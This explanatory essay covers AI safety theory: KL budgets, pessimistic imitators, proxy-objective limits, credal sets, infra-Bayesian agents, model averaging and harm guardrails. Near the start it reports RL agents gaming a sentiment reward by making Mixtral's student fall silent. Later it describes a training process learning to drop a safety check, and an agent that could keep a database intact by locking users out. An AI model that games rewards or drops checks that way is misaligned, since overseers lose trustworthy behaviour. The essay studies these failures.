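The same 2024 paper describes an experiment to look for this effect in a real language model, Mixtral-8x7B. Mixtral and an agent trained by reinforcement learning continued a conversation between a student and a teacher, with Mixtral writing the student's lines and the agent writing the teacher's. A small classifier scored the sentiment of each student reply from 0 to 1, and the agent's reward was the sum of these scores. Each conversation ended after 256 tokens.

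The agent had a KL budget of either 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation, measured from Mixtral's own predictions for the teacher. The network's design enforced this budget. The researchers had first tried the usual fixed penalty per token, but the agents either ignored it once they found a high-scoring strategy or never learned anything.

An empty reply from the student counts as neutral, earning 0.5, and takes up almost no space. With a budget of 20 nats, the agents learned to say nothing. They used much of the budget on the first few replies, and staying silent after that used little more, because Mixtral gives empty lines a higher probability after a run of them. They also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more rewards. With 10 nats, the agents could not fully enforce the silence, but they used nearly all of their budget moving towards it.

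The researchers then asked GPT-3.5-turbo to compare pairs of transcripts:

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Base model and 10-nat agent | Base model, 84.7% | Base model, 71.0% |
| Base model and 20-nat agent | Base model, 88.7% | Base model, 96.0% |
| 10-nat agent and 20-nat agent | 10-nat agent, 82.3% | 10-nat agent, 85.7% |

When Cohen and colleagues doubled the length of the conversations and kept the total divergence budget the same, the average divergence per token halved. Empty replies were about as frequent as before with a budget of 10 nats, and more frequent with 20. Even 20 nats over 256 tokens is only 0.08 nats per token, which sounds negligible. The researchers conclude that developers should track the total divergence.

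They also argue that the agents were further from human behaviour than from Mixtral. A policy that always does something Mixtral does once in 22,000 conversations has a divergence from Mixtral of about 10 nats, since e¹⁰ is about 22,000. They doubt that as many as one in 22,000 of the conversations people collect for training has a teacher who keeps answering with silence. This is a guess about the data, and the comparison is rougher than it looks because the 10-nat agents were silent only part of the time. At the same base rate, a policy that is silent in half of all conversations would have a divergence of only about 4 nats.

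The experiment did not test the theory's claim that policies with near-maximal reward have short descriptions. Silence probably earns the maximum reward, but it is simple for other reasons. The results support the rest of the argument, that an imitator leaves some probability on simple behaviour that people would not show, and an optimiser adopts that behaviour for a small one-off penalty. The evidence comes from one task and six trained agents, after the researchers discarded a seventh that had learned too little. The judge was a weak model even by 2024 standards.

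### Taking the lowest plausible probability

Cohen and colleagues instead propose a pessimistic imitator, which Cohen developed earlier with Marcus Hutter and Neel Nanda. It gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the human gives it, whereas an ordinary Bayesian imitator averages over the models. The pessimistic imitator's probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability it asks a human for help.

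To decide which models are plausible, the imitator ranks them by weight and keeps a model if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the models above it. Suppose three models have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and α is 0.2. The model with weight 0.3 stays, because 0.3 is more than 0.2 × 0.9. The model with weight 0.1 goes, because 0.1 is less than 0.2 × 1. The two remaining models might predict the engineer's next action like this:

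| Action | Model with weight 0.6 | Model with weight 0.3 | Pessimistic imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archive old records | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Rebuild the database | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Delete the backups | 0 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Ask for help | – | – | 0.20 |

Averaging would leave some probability on deleting the backups. The pessimistic imitator rules it out because one plausible model does.

The guarantee requires the true model of the human to be among the candidates. If α is less than δ times that model's initial weight, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true model stays among the plausible ones forever. The imitator then never gives an action a higher probability than the human does. Any limit on a policy's KL divergence from the imitator therefore also applies to its divergence from the human, and the agent will never do something the human would never do. The same inequality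 would protect a quantiliser, because a cap on how much it raises an action's probability relative to the imitator also caps how much it raises it relative to the human.

This also deals with the twins. When E happens, a program and its twin make different predictions, and if both are plausible, most of the probability goes to asking for help.

The drawback is that the agent sometimes stops and waits for a person. If the plausible models disagree completely, every action gets a probability of zero and the agent can only ask. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda proved that the cubes of the probability of asking at each step have a finite sum over all time, so the probability must fall towards zero. It may fall slowly, though. If it fell as one over the square root of the number of steps, the sum would be finite, but the agent would still ask about 2,000 times in its first million steps.

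The condition on α could make this much worse. If the shortest description of the engineer is a million bits long, the true model's initial weight is 2^(−1,000,000) and α must be even smaller. The imitator would then have to keep an enormous number of models, many of which probably disagree in any new situation.

Nobody has built the pessimistic imitator, because computing it exactly is intractable and no good approximation is known. A group of separately trained networks might be a step towards an approximation, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the group covers every relevant explanation of the data. They also expect that staying close to human behaviour would limit the most capable systems.

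### Can a fixed objective be safe?

The methods described so far limit the optimiser because its score may be wrong. Marklund and colleagues ask how much information a score would have to contain before an optimiser without such limits could safely maximise it. They assume that the agent knows the true environment and that its proxy score depends only on outcomes and never changes.

Marklund and colleagues compare two baselines. The contemporary value is the best average result that a policy can achieve without any information about the environment or what people want. For example, a robot controlled by an untrained network falls over, which is useless but harmless, and a coding agent that does nothing leaves an energy grid as it was. The primordial value is the average result when a fully capable agent maximises a goal unrelated to what people want. Such an agent would reshape the world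 to suit that goal, so they expect the primordial value to be far lower. They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold V between the two values.

To stay above the threshold, the proxy must contain at least this much information about what people want:

(1/p) × KL(V ‖ b)

Here b is the primordial value plus half its standard deviation, and the divergence is between two yes-or-no distributions, one with probability V of "yes" and the other with probability b. Each outcome has some probability, averaged over possible environments, that a fully capable agent could bring it about. The attainability p is the highest of these probabilities. We can think of the designer as supplying a list of safe outcomes, which needs about 1/p entries because any one of them may turn out to be impossible.

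With V = 0.5 and b = 0.001, the divergence is about 4 bits. If p is one in a billion, the proxy needs at least 4 billion bits, or about 500 megabytes. For comparison, a reward model with 7 billion parameters takes up about 14 gigabytes, though only part of that would be information about what people want. The numbers are far larger in Marklund and colleagues' coding example, where describing a single outcome might take terabytes and the list might need millions or billions of outcomes.

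These numbers depend heavily on the theorem's conditions. The basic version requires the values of different outcomes to be independent, so that learning that one outcome is good gives no information about the value of any other. Human values clearly don't meet this condition, and the paper calls this a limitation. A second version lets designers sort outcomes into groups, where all outcomes in a group have the same value and the values of different groups are independent. In this version, p is the probability of reaching a group. If some group is reachable in every environment, p is 1 and the requirement in the example drops from 4 billion bits to 4 bits.

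Marklund and colleagues reply that grouping may not help. They consider environments without chance and assume that all outcomes in a group are equally attainable, which makes p the same for a group as for a single outcome. This assumption implies that in any given environment, either every outcome in a group is possible or none is. That seems wrong for a broad group such as "the database is intact at the end of the year", because in any real year customers' orders rule out almost all the logs that fit this description, but not all of them.

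However, the outcomes in a group that broad differ in value. For example, an agent could keep the database intact by locking everyone out of it. The argument therefore depends on whether an agent can reliably reach some set of outcomes that are all good, and the theorem doesn't show whether such a set exists.

The conditions also require what people want to be independent of which results the environment makes possible. This is doubtful too, because human wants have presumably adapted to what is possible. In the paper's examples, doing nothing usually turns out fairly well. An agent that knows its environment could learn something about human values from this, but an agent with a fixed proxy makes no use of it. Marklund and colleagues suggest updating the objective while the agent works, and they note that a trained network with frozen weights may not be pursuing its training objective at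 all. Their theorem is a good reason to worry about a perfect optimiser with a fixed, outcome-based goal, but their broader claim, that virtually any such goal leads a capable enough agent to catastrophe, depends on conditions that real environments may not meet.

The paper's positive result, called Goldilocks' Law, requires much less. The agent starts from a random choice among the best uninformed policies and maximises the proxy with a KL penalty for departing from that random choice. As long as the starting policies sometimes differ in true value, some proxy and strength of optimisation give a better result than the contemporary value, however little information the proxy is allowed to contain.

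The reason is that weak optimisation changes the average true value in proportion to the covariance between proxy and true value among the starting policies, so optimising any proxy that tends to rate better policies higher helps at first. But the theorem does not give the size of the gain or a way to find the right strength of optimisation. It also assumes that the starting distribution is known exactly, whereas developers who use a learned imitation of human behaviour face the problem that Cohen and colleagues describe.

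## What a probability distribution over an agent's outcomes describes

The limits in the last section all depend on a probability that someone has to supply. For example, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 makes a disaster at most 100 times as likely as it is under the base distribution, which is reassuring only if someone knows how likely it is under that distribution. That probability comes from an outcome distribution. Separating what the agent does from how the world responds makes it easier to see what evidence supports the probability.

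### Splitting up the probability of harm

Let s be a situation the agent may face, including everything it has observed, and let a be an action it may take there. The probability that a job ends in harm is

P(harm) = Σₛ P(s) × Σₐ π(a | s) × P(harm | s, a)

Here P(s) is how often situation s arises, π(a | s) is the agent's policy, which gives the probability that it takes action a in that situation, and P(harm | s, a) is the probability that harm follows.

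Suppose 5% of the company's servers have no backup, the agent runs a repair script on 10% of those, and the script wipes a server once in 100 runs. The company then permanently loses data in 1 of every 20,000 jobs (0.05 × 0.10 × 0.01 = 0.00005).

Each factor needs its own evidence. An inventory shows how many servers lack a backup now, and this is a good estimate for next year if next year's servers are similar. The company can estimate the policy by putting the agent in a simulated situation many times and counting how often it takes each action, which puts no data at risk. The script's failure rate doesn't depend on who runs it, so records of human engineers running it are evidence too. If the developer releases a new version of the agent, the policy may be the only factor that needs new tests.

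Relative errors in the factors multiply. If all three are too low by a factor of 3, the product is too low by a factor of 27. Leaving a situation out of the sum can cause a larger error. If one job in 1,000 involves a server on which the agent always runs the script and the script always destroys the data, that situation adds 0.001 to the sum, which is twenty times the total above.

In a long task, the agent's earlier actions affect its later situations, so the sum has to run over whole histories. With ten possible actions at each of 20 steps, there are 10²⁰ sequences of actions, before counting the ways the world might respond. In practice, people group histories into a few classes and estimate an average for each.

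The world may also respond to the agent's policy as well as to single actions. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of autonomous vehicles whose driving style human drivers learn to anticipate. Similarly, if the company's staff learn that the agent always looks for a backup first, they may stop making backups. P(s) then depends on π, and figures from before the agent arrived no longer apply.

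### Chosen actions and imposed actions

Suppose the agent also deletes old files. Of every 1,000 files it considers, 200 are still in use, and deleting any of those does harm. If it deleted files at random, about 20% of its deletions would be harmful. But it checks each file first, and the check flags 192 of the 200 files in use and none of the others. It deletes the 808 unflagged files, of which 8 are in use, so about 1% of its deletions are harmful.

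Both figures are correct, but they describe different situations. The 1% is the probability of harm given that the agent chose to delete a file, written P(harm | delete). The 20% is the probability of harm if someone forced the deletion regardless of what the check found, usually written P(harm | do(delete)). The "do" notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causation. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) explains it as replacing whatever normally determines a variable with a fixed value.

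The two probabilities differ only in how they weight the situations:

P(harm | delete) = Σₛ P(s | delete) × P(harm | s, delete)

P(harm | do(delete)) = Σₛ P(s) × P(harm | s, delete)

In the first line, all the weight is on unflagged files. The second line includes the 19.2% of files that the check flags, all of which are in use.

The company needs the 1% to forecast what the agent will do if nobody changes it, but often needs something closer to the 20% to decide whether to change it. A training process might reward faster work and use a model fitted to the agent's logs. In those logs, 99% of deletions are harmless, so dropping the check appears to save time without adding harm. Demski and Garrabrant call this kind of failure causal Goodhart and compare it to carrying an umbrella to make it rain, since umbrellas are correlated with rain but don't cause it.

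Bellot and colleagues note that an observer can calculate the imposed probability from logs if the agent sometimes takes each available action in every situation and the observer sees all the agent's inputs. In this example, the agent never deletes a flagged file, so its logs contain no evidence of what would happen if it did. If the logs also omit the result of the check, even a careful analyst will find only the 1%.

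### Why nobody can write down the whole model

The sum would give the exact probability of harm if every factor had its true value. No human or machine can know all these values, partly because a modeller inside the world is too small to hold an exact model of it, as explained in the first section.

A predictor that is part of the world lacks room to model all of it, and its predictions can also change what they predict. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone mapping the route of an unfinished road while the builders look at each map and build the road somewhere else, so no map can be right. A risk estimate can have a milder form of this problem, for example if staff read that an agent is safe and stop supervising it.

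A modeller can also have a complete description of something without knowing what follows from it. Demski and Garrabrant call this logical uncertainty. The company might have every weight in the agent's network, but it would still have to run the network on a given input to learn the output, and it cannot test every input.

Predicting another capable reasoner is even harder. Gelb (2025) argues in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* that if a predictor has a perfect model of Bob, then Bob can't have a perfect model of the predictor, because that model would contain a perfect model of Bob himself. Reflective oracles, a construction in game theory, let agents give some probability to one another's true behaviour, but as Demski and Garrabrant point out, the construction requires agents with unlimited computing power.

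Even when every hypothesis is false, the predictions of Bayesian reasoning are never much worse in total than those of any single hypothesis it started with. If a hypothesis had an initial weight of 1/1,000, the total log loss is at most ln 1,000, or about 6.9 nats, higher than that hypothesis's, however long the sequence. This guarantee is little help if all the hypotheses predict badly. Gelb describes an agent that assumes it is watching a coin with a fixed bias, when the sequence is actually one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on. By the end of each long run, the agent gives a probability of about 2/3 to the side that has just come up, and that side then doesn't appear at all in the next run. The agent's probability for heads swings between about 1/3 and 2/3 forever.

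One commenter on Gelb's post doubted that learning requires an exact model. Suppose a black box takes a network of points and returns either the size of the largest group of points that are all directly connected to each other, or the size of the largest group with no connections between them. Both are very hard to compute in general. But a learner can tell which one the box computes by giving it a network in which every point is connected to every other. The box will return the number of points if it computes the first, and 1 if it computes the second. The reply was that such cases are contrived, and that no hypothesis class anyone could write down and learn from would contain an exact description of the universe.

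An exact model seems out of reach, but some useful facts do not require one. Demski and Garrabrant make a related point about trust with the example of a driver who plans the route to a new city and leaves the individual steps to a future self. Similarly, the company might establish that its agent never deletes a flagged file, even if it cannot predict which files the agent will delete.

### What behaviour reveals about a new environment

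In a paper at the machine learning conference ICML, Bellot and colleagues work out how much an observer can predict about an agent from its past behaviour alone. They assume that the agent chooses as if it had a world model, a set of cause-and-effect rules that the observer can't see. They also assume that this model is exactly right about the effects of every decision in the training environment (competence), and that the agent takes the decision with the highest expected utility according to the model (optimality). The observer sees the agent's decisions, the circumstances of each decision and the resulting utilities.

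Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. In the training data, 40% of patients have blood pressure in a certain state. Treatment B works for all of these patients, and treatment A works for half of them. The observer wants to know which treatment the AI will choose for patients who also take a second drug that puts everyone into that state.

For the other 60% of patients, the data say nothing about what happens in the new state. The AI's model could have a treatment working for all of them or for none, and still match everything in training:

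| | Treatment A works for | Treatment B works for |
|---|---|---|
| Patients already in the state, as a share of all patients | 20% | 40% |
| All patients in the state: possible beliefs | 20% to 80% | 40% to 100% |
| One world model that fits the data | 20% | 80% |
| Another world model that fits the data | 80% | 40% |

An AI with the first model will choose B and one with the second will choose A. The AI's estimate of B's advantage over A can be anything from −0.4 to 0.8. An observer can rule out a treatment only if its highest possible success rate is below the other's lowest.

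If treatment doesn't affect the state, the observer can therefore rule out a treatment only if more than half of the patients are already in that state. Let z be the share of patients in the state. The better treatment's lowest rate is at most z and the worse treatment's highest rate is at least 1 − z, so z must exceed 1 − z. If 90% of patients were in the state, and B worked for 80% of all patients and A for 30%, the ranges would be 80% to 90% and 30% to 40%, and the observer could be sure that the AI would not choose A. When conditions are rare in training, an observer can't rule out choices this way from behaviour alone, even if the agent is perfectly competent.

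Weaker assumptions give wider ranges:

| What the observer knows or assumes | Advantage of B over A |
|---|---|
| Everyone moves into the state; the AI is fully competent | −0.40 to 0.80 |
| The same, but the AI's probabilities may be wrong by up to 0.1 | −0.60 to 0.90 |
| The AI pursues its own measure of success, which counts at least 90% of real successes | −0.64 to 0.82 |
| The state's share rises from 40% to 90%, for unknown reasons | −0.55 to 1 |
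| Something about the state changes, but not how | −1 to 1 |

For the second row, Bellot and colleagues report −0.55 and 0.88 from a random search. The slightly wider limits shown come from moving a tenth of the probability to the worst place under each treatment. The last row is a theorem that holds for any data. Watching the agent in several environments narrows the range, as does knowing something about which variables affect which.

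Assuming that agents are competent and optimal makes them easier to predict, so in that respect real agents should be less predictable than the bounds imply. But the bounds also treat every world model that fits the data as possible, including very contrived ones. A trained network probably generalises in more regular ways, and an observer who knew how it generalises could predict more. The bounds therefore limit what an observer can infer from behaviour alone, but other kinds of evidence could improve the predictions.

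### How missing information turns a number into a range

The calculation of one loss in 20,000 jobs used the agent's rate of running the script on servers without a backup. Suppose the company knows only that the agent runs the script in 10% of jobs overall, and that 5% of servers have no backup. How often does the script run on a server without a backup?

If the agent refuses to run the script without a backup, the answer is never. If neglected servers both break down and lack backups, the agent may run the script on every one of them, and the answer is 5%. For any two events with probabilities p and r,

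max(0, p + r − 1) ≤ P(both) ≤ min(p, r)

Multiplying 0.10 by 0.05 gives 0.005, but this is correct only if the two events are independent, and the company has no evidence that they are. The script fails once in 100 runs, so the probability of losing data is between 0 and 0.0005 per job. Assuming independence gives 0.00005, which could be too low by a factor of ten.

The same arithmetic applies to harm in the medical example. Treatment A works for 40% of the original patients and B for 60%. B harms a patient, compared with A, if A would have worked and B does not. From these data, the share of patients harmed could be anywhere from 0% to 40%. Bellot and colleagues have a theorem for such cases, but its printed formula limits how often both treatments work rather than how often B does harm. If both treatments always worked, the formula would give a harm rate of 100% instead of zero.

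Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, uses the term partial probability distribution for a set of probabilities that covers some events but not others. At least one complete distribution must match every probability in the set. If all the matching distributions give the same probability for another event, the partial distribution implies that probability too. For example, if the company learns that 14% of jobs involve the script, a missing backup or both, then both must occur together in 10% + 5% − 14% = 1% of jobs. Without the 14% figure, the probability of both could take any value from 0 to 5%.

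Those complete distributions form a credal set, which is a set of probability distributions that is closed (it includes its boundary) and convex (it includes every weighted average of any two members). *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) traces the term to the philosopher Isaac Levi. Each member gives an expected value for a decision, and the lowest and highest of these values are called the lower and upper expectations.

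*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) describes a betting interpretation. If a contract pays 1,000 units when the script runs on a server without a backup, someone who gives that event a single probability of 0.005 would buy or sell the contract at 5 units. Someone who gives it a range from 0 to 0.05 would pay nothing for the contract but would want 50 units to sell it. The gap between those two prices reflects how much that person doesn't know.

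A credal set can also come from data. *Credal Learning Theory* (2024) proposes inferring one from several training sets when the conditions in use may differ from those in any single training set. If 2%, 5% and 9% of servers lacked backups at three earlier customers, a simple version would allow every rate from 2% to 9% at the next customer.

### Planning for the worst case

A range does not say what to do. In *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, Diffractor and Vanessa Kosoy (2020) propose choosing the policy whose lowest expected utility over the set is highest. If C is the credal set, the policy maximises

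min over P in C of Σₒ P(o | π) u(o)

They call the imaginary opponent who picks the worst member of C "Murphy". In infra-Bayesianism, the theory they develop from this, each hypothesis is a set of distributions. A hypothesis can then describe one regularity, such as "every other bit is 0", and leave the rest of the world unspecified. They hope that such a partial description can be true even though no complete description the agent can consider is true.

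Gelb illustrates the rule with a bet. A powerful predictor chooses one of two yes-or-no questions, each of which has the answer "yes" with probability 1/2. The player may answer or decline, and wins 1.1 for a right answer or loses 1 for a wrong one. Bob, an ordinary Bayesian, assumes that the choice of question has nothing to do with whether he will be right, so he expects to gain 0.05 per round and plays. But the predictor asks a question he will get wrong whenever there is one, which is three times in four, so his true average is 0.25 × 1.1 − 0.75 = −0.475. Ingrid, who uses a credal set, allows for every link between the choice of question and the answer. Her worst case from playing is a loss, so she declines.

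Bob made the same kind of mistake as in the script calculation. He knew the separate probabilities and assumed independence, while something else was selecting the cases where that assumption failed. He could also avoid the mistake by assigning some probability to the predictor anticipating him, but he would first have to think of that possibility.

An agent that plans for the worst case must track extra information to keep its plan consistent as evidence arrives. Diffractor and Kosoy consider an agent that sees the result of a fair coin flip and then says "heads" or "tails", without knowing which of two environments it is in. In the first, it earns 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In the second, if the coin shows tails, it earns 0.5 whatever it says. If the coin shows heads, it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

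| Policy | First environment | Second environment | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always say "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Say what the coin shows | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Always saying "tails" is the better plan. But if the coin shows heads and the agent reconsiders from scratch, each answer gives a reward of 1 in one environment and 0 in the other. The answers then look equally good, so the agent may abandon its plan. To stick to it, the agent has to remember the reward it would have received had the coin shown tails, which adds 0.5 to its average reward in the first environment and 0.25 in the second. Infra-Bayesian hypotheses therefore include such an amount alongside each distribution.

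Aryal and colleagues built what they describe as the first working agent of this type, for simple repeated choices, and tested it on a slot machine with two arms. One arm paid out with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3. In a "risky" world, the better arm also had a small chance of costing 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent treated the type of world as a worst-case question, while the Bayesian agents started with a probability for it. Regret is the expected amount lost compared with the best choice:

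| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Median regret | Runs with a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 99% | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 609.6 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 0.4 | 1.5% |

In risky worlds, the worst-case agent did as well as a Bayesian agent with the right prior and far better than one with a badly wrong prior. In mostly safe worlds, its regret was about 100 times that of the Bayesian agent. Each pull of the worse arm adds 0.4 to regret there, so a regret of 39.6 equals 99 such pulls, nearly the whole run.

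This demonstration used two arms and a prior that the researchers deliberately made wrong. The researchers also say that their agent handles only small sets of hypotheses and single-step decisions. In another test, the first arm had an unknown probability of reward between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second between 0.4 and 0.8. The worst-case rule picked the second arm, but the researchers note that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would have done the same.

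In that test the agent knew its credal set from the start. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) looks for algorithms whose regret stays bounded whichever hypothesis in a given class is true. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* also studies agents that have to learn the right set, and compares them with what the true hypothesis guarantees in its worst case, which is an easier standard than the best result in hindsight.

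### Are ranges too wide to act on?

A range of probabilities often includes both values that would make an action perfectly safe and values that would make it far too dangerous. A single number avoids this problem, but it looks the same whether it comes from a million trials or from an unsupported assumption of independence. How much each problem matters depends on the decision.

Suppose letting the agent use the repair script saves the company 20 units per job, and the probability of losing data is between 0 and 0.0005. If the data are worth 10,000 units, the expected loss is at most 5 units, so the company should allow the script. The company can decide this without knowing a lower limit above zero for the probability.

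If the data are worth 100,000 units, the expected loss could be anything from 0 to 50. Assuming independence gives 5, which makes the script worth using, while the worst-case rule rules it out. The range also shows that the company should find out how often the agent runs the script on servers without a backup, since the script is worth using if that rate is below 40%. If the rate were 40%, six independent trials on such servers would all pass less than 5% of the time, so six clean trials would be fairly good evidence that the rate is lower. Someone who had only the single probability obtained by assuming independence would have seen no reason to run those trials.

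The complaint about wide ranges is strongest when no test is practical. For a new storage engine that nobody has used, a cautious range for the probability of failure might run from almost zero to near certainty, and the worst-case rule would reject every new engine. The old engine may have unknown faults too, and if every option could end in disaster, the rule's choice depends on which disasters the modeller thought to include. In the slot machine experiment, the figures imply that always pulling the better arm loses about 960 over a run in a risky world, while always avoiding it loses 40 in a safe one. Someone who knew which arm was better should therefore avoid it only if the probability of a risky world were above 4%, but the worst-case agent avoids it at any probability above zero.

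*Regularized e-processes* (2024), a paper on statistical inference, sensibly argues that ambiguity is no reason to ignore partial information. Someone with good reason to think a risky world unlikely should use that knowledge, for example by weighting rival models, some or all of which may themselves be sets. But if they know only a range, they should not invent a number within it.

A credal set can also be wrong. Its worst case is a guarantee only if the set contains the true distribution. If the backup monitor is broken, for example, the true share of servers without a backup may not be 5%. A wide set is more likely to be right than a single distribution, but the optimiser's curse still applies. An agent that picks the plan with the lowest upper limit on risk will tend to pick one whose limit is too low.

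## Combining several models and allowing for all of them being wrong

A credal set treats all its members alike. If the evidence favours some models over others, the usual method is Bayesian model averaging, which takes a weighted average of the models' predictions. Each model's weight is proportional to the product of its prior weight and the probability it gave to the data.

Suppose the company is deciding whether its agent may rebuild a database on a new storage engine. The main model has a weight of 0.999 and puts the probability of losing the data at one in a million. Another model, with a weight of 0.001, assumes that the engine handles rebuilds differently and puts the probability at one half. The average is

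0.999 × 0.000001 + 0.001 × 0.5 ≈ 0.0005

Almost all of this average comes from the model that the company considers very unlikely. The break-even probability for the rebuild in the first section was five in a million, so the company would approve the rebuild if it used only the main model, but would reject it using the average. Refining the main model hardly helps, because the average would fall by only 0.2% even if that model's estimate fell to one in a billion.

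Evidence helps if the two models give it different probabilities. Each clean rebuild on a test copy of the new engine halves the unlikely model's odds, so ten of them bring the average down to about 1.5 in a million. If that model had put the probability at 1% instead of one half, the company would need about 90 clean rebuilds to bring the average below break-even. No number of rebuilds on the old engine would change the weights, because the two models give the same probabilities there.

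*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes an AI that assigns probabilities to all the theories that fit its data, favouring simpler ones, because an AI that commits to a single theory can be both wrong and overconfident.

### When no candidate is true

*Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* (2017) notes that Bayesian averaging is optimal if the candidates include the true model and the prior is right. Statisticians call a setting "M-open" if they know that the true model is not among the candidates and they cannot write it down. AI agents almost always work in M-open settings. *Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings* (2026) warns that Bayesian averaging in such settings can put most of its weight on a few candidates, which amounts to selecting a model.

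For example, suppose 5% of the company's jobs overrun. Model A predicts 4% and model B predicts 10%, so both are wrong. After 1,000 jobs with 50 overruns, A's weight relative to B's has grown by a factor of about 5 million. Now suppose that A estimates the risk of data loss on the new engine at one in a million and B estimates it at 1%. If the models started with equal weights, the weighted average of these estimates has fallen from 0.5% to about one in a million. The logs contain no jobs on the new engine, so the average fell only because B was worse at predicting overruns.

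Stacking, an alternative to Bayesian averaging, chooses the weights that best predict held-out cases. Here it would give B a weight of one sixth, because that mixture predicts exactly 5% overruns. The average risk of data loss would then be about 0.17%. This is more cautious, but only by luck, because stacking would have given B no weight if B had predicted 2% overruns.

*Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) reports that the main objection to averaging models known to be false is the tension in giving them prior probabilities. It also quotes the defence that a mixture of wrong models can approximate the truth better than any one of them. This is a good reason to average when predicting overruns, but a weaker one when estimating the probability of a rare harm. An average can't exceed the highest estimate in it, so if every model leaves out the same hazard, averaging them won't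 correct the omission.

### The probability that the analysis is flawed

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, proposed a way to allow for this. Let X be the catastrophe, and let A be the event that the analysis of its risk is sound. An analyst who reports a tiny risk has estimated P(X | A), but the decision depends on

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

Suppose a report claims a risk of one in a billion. If the report has a 0.001 chance of a serious flaw, and the chance of catastrophe given a flaw is 0.01, then

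P(X) ≈ 0.000000001 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.00001

This is one in 100,000, or ten thousand times the reported risk. (Ord and colleagues use 0.001 for both numbers in their example and get just over one in a million.) A smaller reported risk would not change the answer. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider. The same two allowances for error would still raise that risk to one in 100,000.

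A flaw could also mean that the true risk is lower than the report's estimate. But an estimate of one in a billion can be too high by at most one in a billion, while it can be too low by far more.

Ord and colleagues use records of past mistakes to estimate the chance of a flaw. One analysis of biomedical papers estimated that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of them if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the true rate of serious flaws is probably higher. Hospital staff get about 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong, even though lives depend on them. From these records, Ord and colleagues consider a 0.1% chance of error per simple calculation reasonable. The chance of a flaw also grows with the number of steps. A safety analysis for an earlier collider took about 30 steps to put the risk below two in a billion per year, and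 even a one-in-10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance that the analysis was flawed.

"Probing the Improbable" suggests estimating separately whether the background theory is adequate, whether the model applies it adequately, and whether the calculations are correct. A company could also record how often its own risk analyses turn out to be seriously flawed. If it followed up 2,000 analyses and found no serious flaws, it could be fairly confident that the rate of such flaws was below about 0.15%, at least for similar cases.

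The chance of catastrophe given a flaw is much harder to estimate. A natural starting point is the rate at which similar unreviewed actions do harm. If one in 100 unreviewed rebuild plans destroys data, the risk after a worthless review is still 0.01. But this may be too low, because the thing the analysis missed can be the thing that causes the harm. Before the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954, the designers left a reaction involving lithium-7 out of their model. That reaction raised the bomb's yield to 15 megatons, when they had predicted 4 to 8.

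New risks have no such base rate. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), an essay on public risk assessment, argues that people must then work with imprecise and contested expert judgements, because doing nothing is also a choice. A forum writer, bgarfinkel, adds that estimates of hard-to-analyse risks depend heavily on the prior, since evidence and argument can change them only so far. The formula is therefore more useful for testing claims of very low probability than for calculating a risk. Anyone who claims that a risk is one in a billion also has to defend two other numbers, which few reports try to do.

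A separate argument for the same conclusion can reduce the problem. If two arguments each have a 0.001 chance of a flaw and their flaws are independent, both are flawed once in a million cases. However, two neural networks trained on the same logs tend to have the same gaps, so their agreement is much weaker evidence.

Critics object that this reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that without a plausible mechanism, not dropping the pencil is just as likely to be disastrous, so the two risks cancel. Similarly, the chance of an unanalysed flaw in the agent's rebuild plan is a reason to prefer the archive plan only if the archive plan is less likely to have one.

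### Bounding harm without knowing the true model

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues study a guardrail that rejects an action when its estimated probability of harm exceeds a limit. They compare the problem to a committee of equally wise people, one of whom has the correct theory of the world. Averaging the members' estimates can miss a danger if the correct member is in the minority. The highest estimate cannot be too low, because it is at least as high as the correct member's. When some theories are more plausible than others, the guardrail needs a rule for which ones to consider.

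The simpler result assumes that the data are independent draws from a fixed distribution. The guardrail multiplies each theory's weight by that theory's probability of harm, then uses the probability of harm from the theory with the highest product. Suppose the true theory has a weight of 0.6 and gives harm a probability of 1%, while a rival has a weight of 0.3 and gives 5%. The products are 0.006 and 0.015, so the guardrail uses 5%, a cautious overestimate of the true 1%.

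This always works once the true theory has the highest weight. The chosen theory then has at least as high a product as the true one and no more weight, so its probability of harm must be at least as high. With enough data, the true theory gets the highest weight and keeps it, but nobody can tell when that has happened. Before then, the rule can underestimate the probability of harm. If the true theory has a weight of 0.1 and gives harm a probability of 5%, while a rival has a weight of 0.9 and gives 1%, the rival has the higher product, so the guardrail uses 1%.

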